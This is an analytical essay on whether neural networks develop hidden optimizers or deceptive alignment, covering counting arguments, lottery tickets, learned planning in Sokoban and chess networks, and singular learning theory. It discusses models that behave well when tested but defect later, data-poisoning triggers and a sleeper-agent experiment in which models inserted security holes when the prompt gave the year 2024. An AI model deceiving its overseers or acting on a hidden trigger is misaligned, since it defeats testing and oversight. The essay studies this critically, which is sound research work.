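In his paper, Wilson also challenges the idea that double descent reveals something special about neural networks. He traces it to work published in 1989 and reproduces it with linear models. In his view, a model can safely have a huge range of possible solutions as long as it prefers the simpler ones that fit.

A decades-old theorem makes this precise. Suppose someone fixes a code for describing models before seeing the data, and the trained model takes *b* bits to describe in it. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

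test error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of training examples. The number of weights does not appear. If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and its description takes 8,000 bits, its test error is at most 24% with 95% confidence, whether it has a thousand weights or a billion.

Wilson's account makes premise 3 more plausible, but it also weakens the connection between double descent and hidden optimizers. A linear regression model has the same peak and second descent but doesn't search for anything, so the curve alone is no evidence that a network has learned to search.

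Another problem with the step to deception is that the theorem holds only for new examples from the same source as the training data, and the experiments measured test error on such examples. A deceptive model would behave well on them, so it could have the same test error as an honest model at every size. Measurements of double descent therefore could not distinguish the two.

### Counting the deceptive models

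A more direct argument for expecting deception does not depend on double descent. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compared models to Christians. A model like Christ wants exactly what God wants, which it can do in essentially one way. A model like Martin Luther follows the Bible, which it can do in a few more ways. A model like Blaise Pascal behaves well because it expects to benefit, and it could want almost anything.

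Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Among all the functions that fit a set of training data, those that fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed, so by the same reasoning networks should never generalize. In one of their examples, a network is trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function could give any of 19,999 answers to each one outside the training set. Almost all of these functions are useless, but the network learned to add. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more of the bad functions. They usually generalize better, which Hubinger had used in 2019 as a reason to expect hidden optimizers.

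Training can also reach bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training passed close to networks like these but ended at one that got 98.5% right.

Hubinger and others answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. A commenter on a companion post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), said that people associated with counting arguments, such as Hubinger, do not usually endorse counting functions. One can count programs instead. A short program for drawing a line leaves room for comments and other filler, so many programs draw the same line. A function that needs *b* bits gets a weight proportional to 2⁻*ᵇ*, so simple functions can outweigh complex ones even though there are fewer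 of them.

This repairs the argument but makes its conclusion depend on unknown quantities. Suppose an honest model takes 30 bits and each deceptive one takes 40, because it must also compute when to pretend. Each deceptive model is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely than the honest one, so deception is more likely overall only if there are more than 1,024 such models. The addition experiment shows that training strongly favours some functions over others, but it cannot establish the difference in length or the number of deceptive models for a real system.

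Belrose and Pope also argue that simplicity counts against deception, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does. A deceptive model would have to change its behaviour abruptly after noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested. Simplicity here means smoothness, whereas in the reply about programs it means shortness. Maxwell's 2019 distinction therefore affects whether simplicity is a reason to expect deception or to doubt it.

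Belrose and Pope put the chance that deception will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody about overfitting refutes the crude counting argument, but it only weakly supports such a low estimate. As one commenter noted, researchers have already put great effort into preventing overfitting. They could also tell when they had failed by testing models on held-out examples, which might not reveal deception.

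A participant in the same discussion cited an experiment that bears more directly on goals. An agent was trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. It learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, even though many wrong goals would also have fitted the new data. But the agent could not represent its own training, so it could not pretend to have the intended goal. A closer test would use models that can represent their own training, vary how many goals would give them a reason to pretend, and count how often repeated training runs produce a model that pretends.

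### Winning tickets

In his first post on double descent, Hubinger suggested that lottery tickets might explain the second descent. At the peak, training would need every weight to fit the data, but past the peak it could concentrate on a few promising parts of the network. He presented this as speculation and did not test it.

The lottery ticket hypothesis comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT. They proposed in 2018 that a large untrained network contains a much smaller subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy if it is trained alone for no longer than the full network. They found such tickets by pruning:

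1. Save the network's random starting weights.
2. Train the whole network.
3. Remove a share of the weights, such as the 20% closest to zero.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train what is left.

After seven rounds of removing 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% of the original weights are left. On handwritten digits, a subnetwork of about this size learned faster than the full network and was slightly more accurate. When Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetwork new random starting weights, it learned more slowly and did worse, so its success depended on its original starting weights as well as on which connections survived.

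The researchers could identify the winning ticket only after training the full network. The ticket could learn the task well, but it had to be trained again before it could do the task. For larger image networks, Frankle and colleagues found in 2019 that resetting the ticket's weights to their starting values often didn't work, and that they had to use values from slightly later in training.

### Could deceptive subnetworks be there from the start?

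Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered a much stronger version of the hypothesis in 2021. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski wrote that some versions seem to imply that untrained networks "already contain deceptive agents". The argument runs as follows:

1. Call the actual training *T*.
2. Someone clever enough could design a different training, *T*′, that produces the same behaviour on the examples in *T* but harmful behaviour on certain others.
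3. If training works by picking out winning tickets, the ticket that *T*′ would pick is already in the network when *T* begins.
4. That ticket does well on *T*, so *T* has no reason to reject it and may pick it too.

Demski first raised this as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but later became less sure it was silly. If the conclusion is right, it is a problem for safety proposals that assume a network is not deceptive at the start of training and try to keep it that way.

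Step 2 is sound. A commenter pointed to research on data poisoning, in which attackers train a network to behave normally unless a chosen trigger appears. In January 2024, a team led by Hubinger at Anthropic similarly trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Because the team trained in this behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would select it.

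The weak point of step 3 is the word "already". Another commenter compared the network to a person who could be brainwashed into committing murder on hearing a codeword. In a sense the "ticket" for this is present now, but it is just the person, who doesn't yet respond to the codeword. In the same way, *T*′ might turn a harmless subnetwork into a deceptive one. Demski agreed that this fits the original hypothesis and would remove the worry.

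A third reply was that deception might not get started, because a faint tendency to deceive might not improve a network's score, just as someone who is very bad at lying gains nothing by trying. Training might then just as easily remove the tendency as strengthen it. Demski answered that anyone whose proposal relies on this has to show that it holds at the start of training.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed a different version of the hypothesis in 2021. He doubted that an untrained network already contains a circuit for recognizing dogs. But if training changes the weights only slightly, by an amount Δ from their starting values *θ*₀, the network's output for an input *x* is approximately

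*f*(*x*; *θ*₀ + Δ) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) + Δ · *g*(*x*)

where *g*(*x*) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at the start. The functions that one can make by choosing Δ form what Wentworth called the parameter tangent space. On his view the tickets are in this space, so they are possible combinations of small changes and not working parts of the untrained network.

Demski thought the brainwashing reply fitted this version less well, because here training can only choose among functions that are available from the start. But the formula also turns training into a regression with *g*(*x*) as the features, which exposes a problem with step 4. In the three-feature example, the weights 0.9, 2.0 and 0 are available from the start and fit both training labels perfectly, but they predict new data very badly. Gradient descent ends at 0.9, 0.02 and 0.20 instead, because that solution is closer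 to the starting point. For training to produce a deceptive function, the function would therefore have to be available, fit the training data and require a smaller change than the other functions that fit. Neither Demski's argument nor Wentworth's formula gives a reason to expect that a deceptive function would require the smaller change.

A later forum exchange reached a similar point. One participant expected training to move mostly toward models that do not represent their own training process, because those are simpler. The other called this a crux and wanted a measure of simplicity that would reliably rule out models that do represent it.

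Wentworth's approximation works best for what Kumar and colleagues call "lazy" training in their theory of grokking, where a network's internal features hardly change. It poorly describes networks that build new features during training, and a model able to plan a deception would probably need to build them.

### What pruning a random network shows

An experiment by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) seems to support Demski's third step best. They started with a large image network and never changed its random weights. They gave each connection a score, used only the connections with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. The resulting subnetwork classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller network trained in the normal way. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so in a sense the random network did contain a dog recognizer.

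This implies little, as a small example shows. From five random weights of 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.47, we can get a weight of 0.27 by keeping the first two and adding them, −0.17 from the second and third, and −0.34 from the last two. With 20 weights, there are 1,048,576 ways to choose which ones to keep. The useful information is in the choice, which Ramanujan's group made using a large set of labelled photographs. The network could not recognize dogs before they removed the other connections.

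Eran Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely imitates any given smaller network whose weights are not too large. Similarly, a long enough page of random letters contains any given sentence if the reader may cross letters out. So if some small network is deceptive, a large enough random network contains an approximation of it, along with approximations of an honest network and of one that mislabels every dog.

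Searching for a deceptive subnetwork by pruning has a problem similar to that of flexible probes, which may compute an answer that the network does not contain. Finding such a subnetwork would mean little unless the same method failed to find equally complicated subnetworks that nobody expects to be there.

Researchers could test Demski's last two steps on small image classifiers. They would train one network to misclassify any picture with a certain trigger in the corner, and train a second from the same starting weights on the same task without the trigger. If ordinary training tends to pick the ticket that *T*′ would have picked, the second network should respond more to that trigger than to similar patterns used in neither training run. If it does not, researchers cannot predict what training will do with a subnetwork just from knowing that it was available at the start.

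## When does a network that learns or plans count as a hidden optimizer?

The arguments from double descent and lottery tickets were about mesa-optimizers that nobody had found. In other cases, researchers had a working network that seemed to learn or plan while its weights stayed fixed, and people disagreed about what to call it.

### Learning with frozen weights

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind described a small recurrent network that could go on learning new tasks after its training had ended. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. It worked like this:

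1. At the start of each episode, a program picks new payout probabilities for the two machines and resets the network's activations.
2. The network chooses a machine. On the next turn, its input consists of that choice, the payout and the number of the turn.
3. This goes on for 100 turns with the same two machines.
4. Over 20,000 episodes, training adjusts the weights to increase the total payout.
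5. The researchers freeze the weights and test the network on 300 new episodes.

With its weights frozen, the network identified the better machine in each new episode. Its wrong choices lost less payout than those of two standard bandit algorithms, but more than those of the Gittins index, which is optimal for this task. These results are for the best five of 100 training settings. When the researchers removed the payout from the input, the network did no better than chance.

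Since the weights can't change, whatever the network learns in an episode has to be in its activations. An easier version of the task, which Wang and colleagues also used, shows how little this may require. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, so a payout from machine A is evidence against machine B. An ideal player needs only a counter *c*, which goes up by 1 when A pays or B doesn't, and down by 1 otherwise. The probability that A is the better machine is then

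3*ᶜ* / (1 + 3*ᶜ*)

and the player should choose A if *c* is above zero and B if it is below. Here is an episode in which B is really the better machine:

| Turn | Choice | Payout | Counter afterwards | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | A | no | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | A | no | −1 | 25% |
| 4 | B | yes | −2 | 10% |
| 5 | B | no | −1 | 25% |
| 6 | B | yes | −2 | 10% |

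The player learns from experience and behaves optimally, but never considers a plan or compares strategies. Wang's networks did about as well as the Gittins index on tasks of this kind. The tests didn't show whether the networks used a counter or something more elaborate.

In another version, the network's behavior looks more like deliberate exploration. Nine of eleven machines pay 1 and one pays 5. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which machine pays 5. The network learned to play the eleventh machine first, although it pays only 0.55 on average and a random choice among the others pays 1.4. It then played the machine that pays 5 for the remaining four turns. But a fixed rule, "play the eleventh machine, then the one its payout identifies", would do the same.

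### Scholl's post and the replies

In 2018 Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way. Adam Scholl summarised their paper and an interview with Botvinick in a 2020 forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. According to Scholl, the DeepMind researchers hadn't been trying to create a second learning algorithm and were surprised when one appeared. They thought one would appear in any system that has a memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of similar tasks. Scholl wrote that he felt alarmed, and called this "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

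Rohin Shah, the newsletter writer who had questioned Hubinger's reading of double descent, replied that the result was ["extremely basic RL theory"]. The best way to play an unknown bandit depends on past payouts, and reinforcement learning usually finds something close to the best policy, so one should expect the learned policy to keep track of them. Shah was dismayed that readers had treated the result as important evidence, since the post had more votes than any other in the Alignment Forum's history at that point.

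Scholl asked why the DeepMind team had been surprised, when most of them had published machine-learning papers before. Shah had no good answer and accepted their surprise as evidence that the result was less obvious than he had claimed. Whether or not the effect first surprised them, the team was producing it on purpose by 2016. Their paper presents it as a method and cites work from 2001 that produced the same effect with ordinary supervised training. In *RL²*, also from 2016, Duan, Schulman and Chen set out to store a fast learning algorithm in a recurrent network by training the network with a slow one. Later theory also favours Shah. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which Botvinick and Wang helped write, cites results showing that this kind of training can produce learning algorithms that are optimal in the Bayesian sense.

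Shah's other objection was that the experiments had tested only behaviour, while most people, he thought, took "mesa-optimization" to depend on the algorithm inside the network. Evan Hubinger agreed that the post contained no evidence about internal structure. This was consistent with his 2019 paper, which had mentioned the DeepMind and *RL²* experiments as the closest anyone had come to producing mesa-optimizers, but not as examples of them.

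Scholl's best counterexample was another of Wang's experiments, in which the network chooses between two actions. The first leads to room X three quarters of the time and to room Y otherwise, and the second does the reverse. One room pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the second action happens to lead to X, and X pays out. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will choose the second action again, while one that looks ahead will switch to the first, which is more likely to lead to X. The network switched, which Scholl thought sounded like search. However, each action's usual room was the same in every episode, so training could have built "if X pays, take the first action" into the weights. Wang and colleagues warned that the behaviour had other possible explanations.

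Scholl joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere. Shah answered that if mesa-optimization just means learning during use, any generally intelligent system will do it, and no experiment should make anyone think it more likely. If it means search, Shah argued, the bandit experiments provide almost no evidence about it. Scholl later added a note about the disagreement to the post, and the moderator who had featured the post withdrew most of the endorsement.

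### In-context learning as gradient descent

Language models also learn with their weights frozen, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given several English words and their French translations in a prompt will often translate the next word correctly. In the bandit debate, nobody knew what algorithm the network was running, but von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed an exact algorithm for a simple case of in-context learning in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022).

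Suppose a prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *xᵢ* and an answer *yᵢ*, followed by a new input *x*. A linear model would predict *w* · *x* for some list of weights *w*. If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error, with learning rate *η*, gives

*w* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢxᵢ*

so that the prediction is

*w* · *x* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *x*)

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It compares the current position with each earlier one to get a score, then adds up the earlier positions' values, each multiplied by its score. Here the score is *xᵢ* · *x* and the value is *yᵢ*. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out ordinary attention's step of rescaling the scores to add up to 1.

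For example, suppose the right answer is always twice the input, and the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the input 3. The sum of *yᵢxᵢ* is 10, so with *η* = 0.4, averaged over the two pairs, the weight is 2 and the prediction is 6, which is correct. But if the prompt gives (1, 2) twice, the weight is 0.8 and the prediction is only 2.4. A single step with a fixed learning rate is crude, but a network with more layers can take more steps.

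Trained networks seem to find this solution. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) showed that a single trained layer of linear attention reached a test loss close to that of one well-tuned step of gradient descent. They could describe a deeper trained network with a formula that had few parameters, but found it hard to interpret as mesa-optimization. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training a one-layer network leads to the one-step solution if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does not.

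The evidence for real language models is mixed. Damai Dai and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-style models behaved similarly whether they saw examples in the prompt or had been fine-tuned on them. A year later, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared the two methods in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that they changed the model's outputs differently. The order of the examples also affected in-context learning and gradient descent differently, whereas order makes no difference in the formula above. Von Oswald's group had expected their account to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

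Even where the mathematics is exact, it doesn't settle whether the layer is an optimizer. The formula for one step of gradient descent is also a sum of the known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. Nothing in the layer searches over different values of *w*. A deep network that improved *w* from layer to layer would more plausibly count as an optimizer, but the gradient descent interpretation became difficult for deep networks.

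### Planning in Sokoban

Another set of experiments began with behaviour and then went beyond it. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one pushed into a corner is stuck and the level may be lost.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It had no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future moves.

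The group defined planning by what an agent does. A planner should generalize to new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time to think. To test whether more time helped, they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They defended their definition by asking whether anyone should deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

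The extra thinking time suggests that the network improves something step by step rather than reacting to the board in a fixed way, but it doesn't show that this something is a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

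They trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time.

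To test whether the network followed these routes, the group built two sets of 200 levels, one for the agent's own walk and one for pushing a box. Every level had a short way and a long way to the same result, and the network normally took the short one. The group then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to those at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, though the results varied a lot from one random probe to another.

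The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues had examples in which it seemed to drop a blocked route and find another, but they had not measured a value for each route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI made such evaluation central to their definition of search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value.

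On harder levels, their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activations changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 82% if it was enough to succeed with any one alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible move, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so. But they couldn't find a value that the network assigned to each plan, and the benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm would have to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network plans but does not search.

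### From a plan to a planning algorithm

A year later, members of the same group changed their answer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they didn't need probes. The network keeps grids of activations with one number for each square, called channels, and many of these correspond to a single direction. A high number in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. The plan develops as follows:

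1. The first layers mark possible moves next to boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths lead a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

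Several interventions support this account. Clearing the stored values in the 59 path channels lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while clearing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. When the group removed the connections behind step 4 in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards.

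The algorithm consists of small local rules, as parts of Othello-GPT seem to. But this network's design applies the same rules to every square, and together they carry out something a programmer would recognise as a search from both ends.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network is proof that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. They regard path strengths as a learned value function and point out that it differs from the training reward. The reward deducted 0.1 points for each step, but a path's strength does not reflect its length. The network tends to choose short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first. The difference is small, because in most levels the result is still the behaviour that the reward was meant to encourage. An agent with a different goal would push boxes somewhere else. One could test whether the network represents its goal separately from its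 routes by writing a false target into the channels that store target locations and checking whether the paths then end there.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers chose the small Sokoban networks because they seemed to plan, whereas volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, to win games. Leela normally combines a neural network with an ordinary search program, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses each move in a single pass through its layers, yet it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

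The group started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the group could test this with activation patching. They changed a detail of the position that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, then copied the resulting activations for one square into the original run. In layer 10, patching the third move's square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first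 move's square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one attention value in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

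This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported some evidence that Leela does compare several lines and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

Leela resembles the hypothetical network in Guez and colleagues' argument because it was trained to match the moves that an engine with a search program preferred. It could have done this with pattern recognition alone, and only experiments on its internals showed that it had also learned some look-ahead.

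But look-ahead doesn't always decide Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted a technique from a 2020 LessWrong post to read off the move Leela would have chosen at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these led to checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the last layers had usually replaced a sacrifice or an attack with a quieter move. When the researchers edited the activations to make Leela less cautious, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

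### Which of these networks are optimizers?

The answer changes with the property that someone considers essential.

| Network | Learns a new task with frozen weights | Looks ahead or plans | Compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit network | yes | not shown | not shown |
| One layer of linear attention | yes | no | no |
| Sokoban network | not tested | yes | disputed |
| Leela | no | yes | some evidence |

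Scholl's post counts a network as a mesa-optimizer if it learns during use. By that definition, the bandit network and the attention layer are mesa-optimizers, but Leela is not, because it keeps nothing from one position to the next. If the criterion is planning instead, Leela and the Sokoban network qualify and the attention layer does not.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition is stricter than either, because it requires the system to search for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting it. Whether it does depends on whether two paths suppressing each other count as a comparison, and whether the strength of a path counts as a score. Taufeeque's group would say yes to both. A sceptic could reply that the stronger path wins the way the heavier side of a scale goes down, without anything evaluating the outcome.

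Leela has a separate output that explicitly estimates who will win. In 97% of the puzzles with a lost solution, this estimate was better after the right move than after the one Leela chose. If Leela picked moves by comparing these estimates, it would have solved nearly all of those puzzles. The estimate is the most obvious candidate for Leela's objective, but it doesn't control Leela's choice in those puzzles. Leela may well use some other objective, or search only in part.

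Abram Demski had suggested separating "mesa-search", which looks through options, from "mesa-control", which simply reacts well, as a thermostat does. One commenter on Scholl's post doubted that a sharp line was possible, because one might build a good approximation of search entirely out of parts that only react. The Sokoban network's path-extending weights look rather like such an approximation.

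### A name or a hypothesis?

The term "mesa-optimizer" only relabeled the bandit networks. The experiments came three years before the term, and Scholl's post added no measurements. Replacing the term with "learns from past payouts" would remove only the alarming claim that training strongly tends to produce hidden optimizers, which the experiments never tested. The term is also largely a label when applied to in-context learning. Von Oswald's group used it in the title of their 2023 paper, but none of the paper's equations or results depends on it.

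The concept of a mesa-optimizer was more useful in the work on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues opened their 2024 paper by worrying that a mesa-optimizer might pursue the wrong goal, which gave them a reason to look for a value attached to each plan as well as the plan itself. At first they found no such value. Hubinger's definition had allowed them to replace the vague question of whether the network "really" plans with a question about particular activations, to which the answer could be no.

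Alignment researchers deserve only part of the credit for this line of research. Guez and colleagues had already asked whether such a network plans, without referring to mesa-optimizers, and Bush's group took their definition of planning from reinforcement learning and neuroscience. The probes and edits came from general interpretability research, including the work on Othello-GPT. The alignment researchers mainly added the insistence on finding an objective. There is still little evidence on that point, because the best-understood planner among these networks has a goal that hardly differs from the one its trainers intended.

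## What did alignment researchers add to singular learning theory?

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, deals with models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Forum writers borrowed its concepts from statistics and then did experiments with them. In the debate over mesa-optimizers, by contrast, they applied their own concept to networks that other people had trained.

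### Why counting weights overstates complexity

Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters. This works if the model is regular, meaning that one setting of the weights fits best and a small change in any direction makes the fit worse. Neural networks are not regular. For example, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any values without affecting the network's output.

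Two tiny models show how much this matters. Suppose the right answer is always 0. A regular model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and a singular model predicts *w*₁*w*₂*x*. With suitably scaled inputs, the excess loss *K* (the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum) is

*K* = *w*₁² + *w*₂² for the regular model

*K* = *w*₁²*w*₂² for the singular model

The regular model is perfect only if both weights are zero, while the singular model is perfect if either weight is zero, so its perfect settings form a cross. The centre of the cross is a singularity, a point where the set of perfect settings has no single tangent.

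If both weights range from −1 to 1, the possible settings form a square. For the regular model, the settings with an excess loss below some small number *ε* fill a circle, which takes up π*ε*/4 of the square. For the singular model, integration gives a share of √*ε* (1 + ½ ln(1/*ε*)).

| *ε* | Regular model | Singular model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

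The share *V*(*ε*) shrinks much more slowly for the singular model. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, expresses this speed as a number *λ*, the learning coefficient:

*λ* = the limit of ln *V*(*ε*) / ln *ε* as *ε* approaches zero

A regular model with *d* weights has *λ* = *d*/2, so the regular model here has *λ* = 1. The singular model has *λ* = 1/2, because the logarithm in its formula does not affect the limit. By this measure, the singular model is as complex as a regular model with one weight, even though it has two.

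### Trading fit against complexity

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every weight setting and gives more probability to the settings that fit the data well. The result is called the posterior. How much of it goes to a particular region of weights depends on the region's free energy, which after *n* examples is approximately

*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n* − (*m* − 1) ln ln *n*

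Here *L* is the lowest loss in the region. The number *m*, called the multiplicity, is 2 for the singular model above and 1 for any regular model. Regions with lower free energy get more of the posterior probability. For a regular model, the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way of penalizing models for extra parameters.

Suppose a network has a crude solution with a loss of 0.51 and *λ* = 5, and an accurate one with a loss of 0.50 and *λ* = 20. Leaving out the small last term, their free energies after 1,000 examples are about 545 and 638, so the learner assigns a higher probability to the crude solution. After 100,000 examples they are about 51,058 and 50,230, and the accurate solution is more probable. The switch happens at around 14,400 examples, where the probability of the accurate solution rises from 1% to 99% over about 1,000 examples. Researchers call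 this a phase transition, by analogy with freezing.

### How the theory reached the forums

Daniel Murfet and his colleagues at the University of Melbourne tried to interest deep learning researchers in singular learning theory before it became popular on the forums. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argued that the usual statistical approximations are wrong for neural networks, and noted that Watanabe's alternative had made little headway in the field.

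Jesse Hoogland, now known for leading Timaeus, wrote one of the posts that introduced singular learning theory to forum readers, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. It came out of the winter 2022 round of a training programme for alignment researchers, where Evan Hubinger mentored him. Hoogland reasoned that more complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters and so simpler functions, which generalize better. He was less confident than the title suggests, mainly because he was unsure whether results about Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent. He also worried that Watanabe's "generalization error" might not be the quantity engineers measure.

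By the following summer, the emphasis had moved from generalization to development. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying how structure forms in a network during training, instead of examining only the finished network. If learning consists of phase transitions, researchers might be able to find them by measuring *λ* and then work out what the network learned at each one. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) described the goal as tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

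In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said that Timaeus was trying to scale tools based on the theory to the most advanced models as quickly as possible. The name "developmental interpretability" has since spread beyond singular learning theory. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses it for a wider range of methods that study models during training.

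### Estimating λ in a trained network

Mathematicians can calculate *λ* exactly only for fairly simple models. Watanabe had already published a way to estimate it in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). Edmund Lau, Murfet and others adapted the idea to a single trained network. Their local learning coefficient considers only the weights near those that training produced, *w*\*. The estimate is

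*nβ* × (average loss of sampled weights near *w*\* − loss at *w*\*)

They draw the samples by running noisy gradient descent on the weights, with a penalty for moving too far from *w*\*. *β* controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the weights can change in many ways without worsening the network's fit to the data, the loss rises only a little during sampling and the estimate is low. For the regular two-weight model, the formula gives exactly 1 if there is no penalty and the weights can take any value. For the singular model, it approaches 1/2 as *n* grows.

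According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Lau's group showed that the coefficient can distinguish models of different complexity even when their training losses are similar. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes another advantage. Lau's group proved that the true coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how one writes down the weights. The sum of squared weights, which caused trouble in the double descent debate, lacks this property.

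Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues then tracked the estimate through the training of small transformers. They found that the networks learned to use their context in distinct stages, and that changes in the estimate could reveal these stages without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. A later version gives each attention head its own coefficient. The researchers used it in a two-layer transformer to observe heads taking on different roles during training and to find a previously unidentified circuit.

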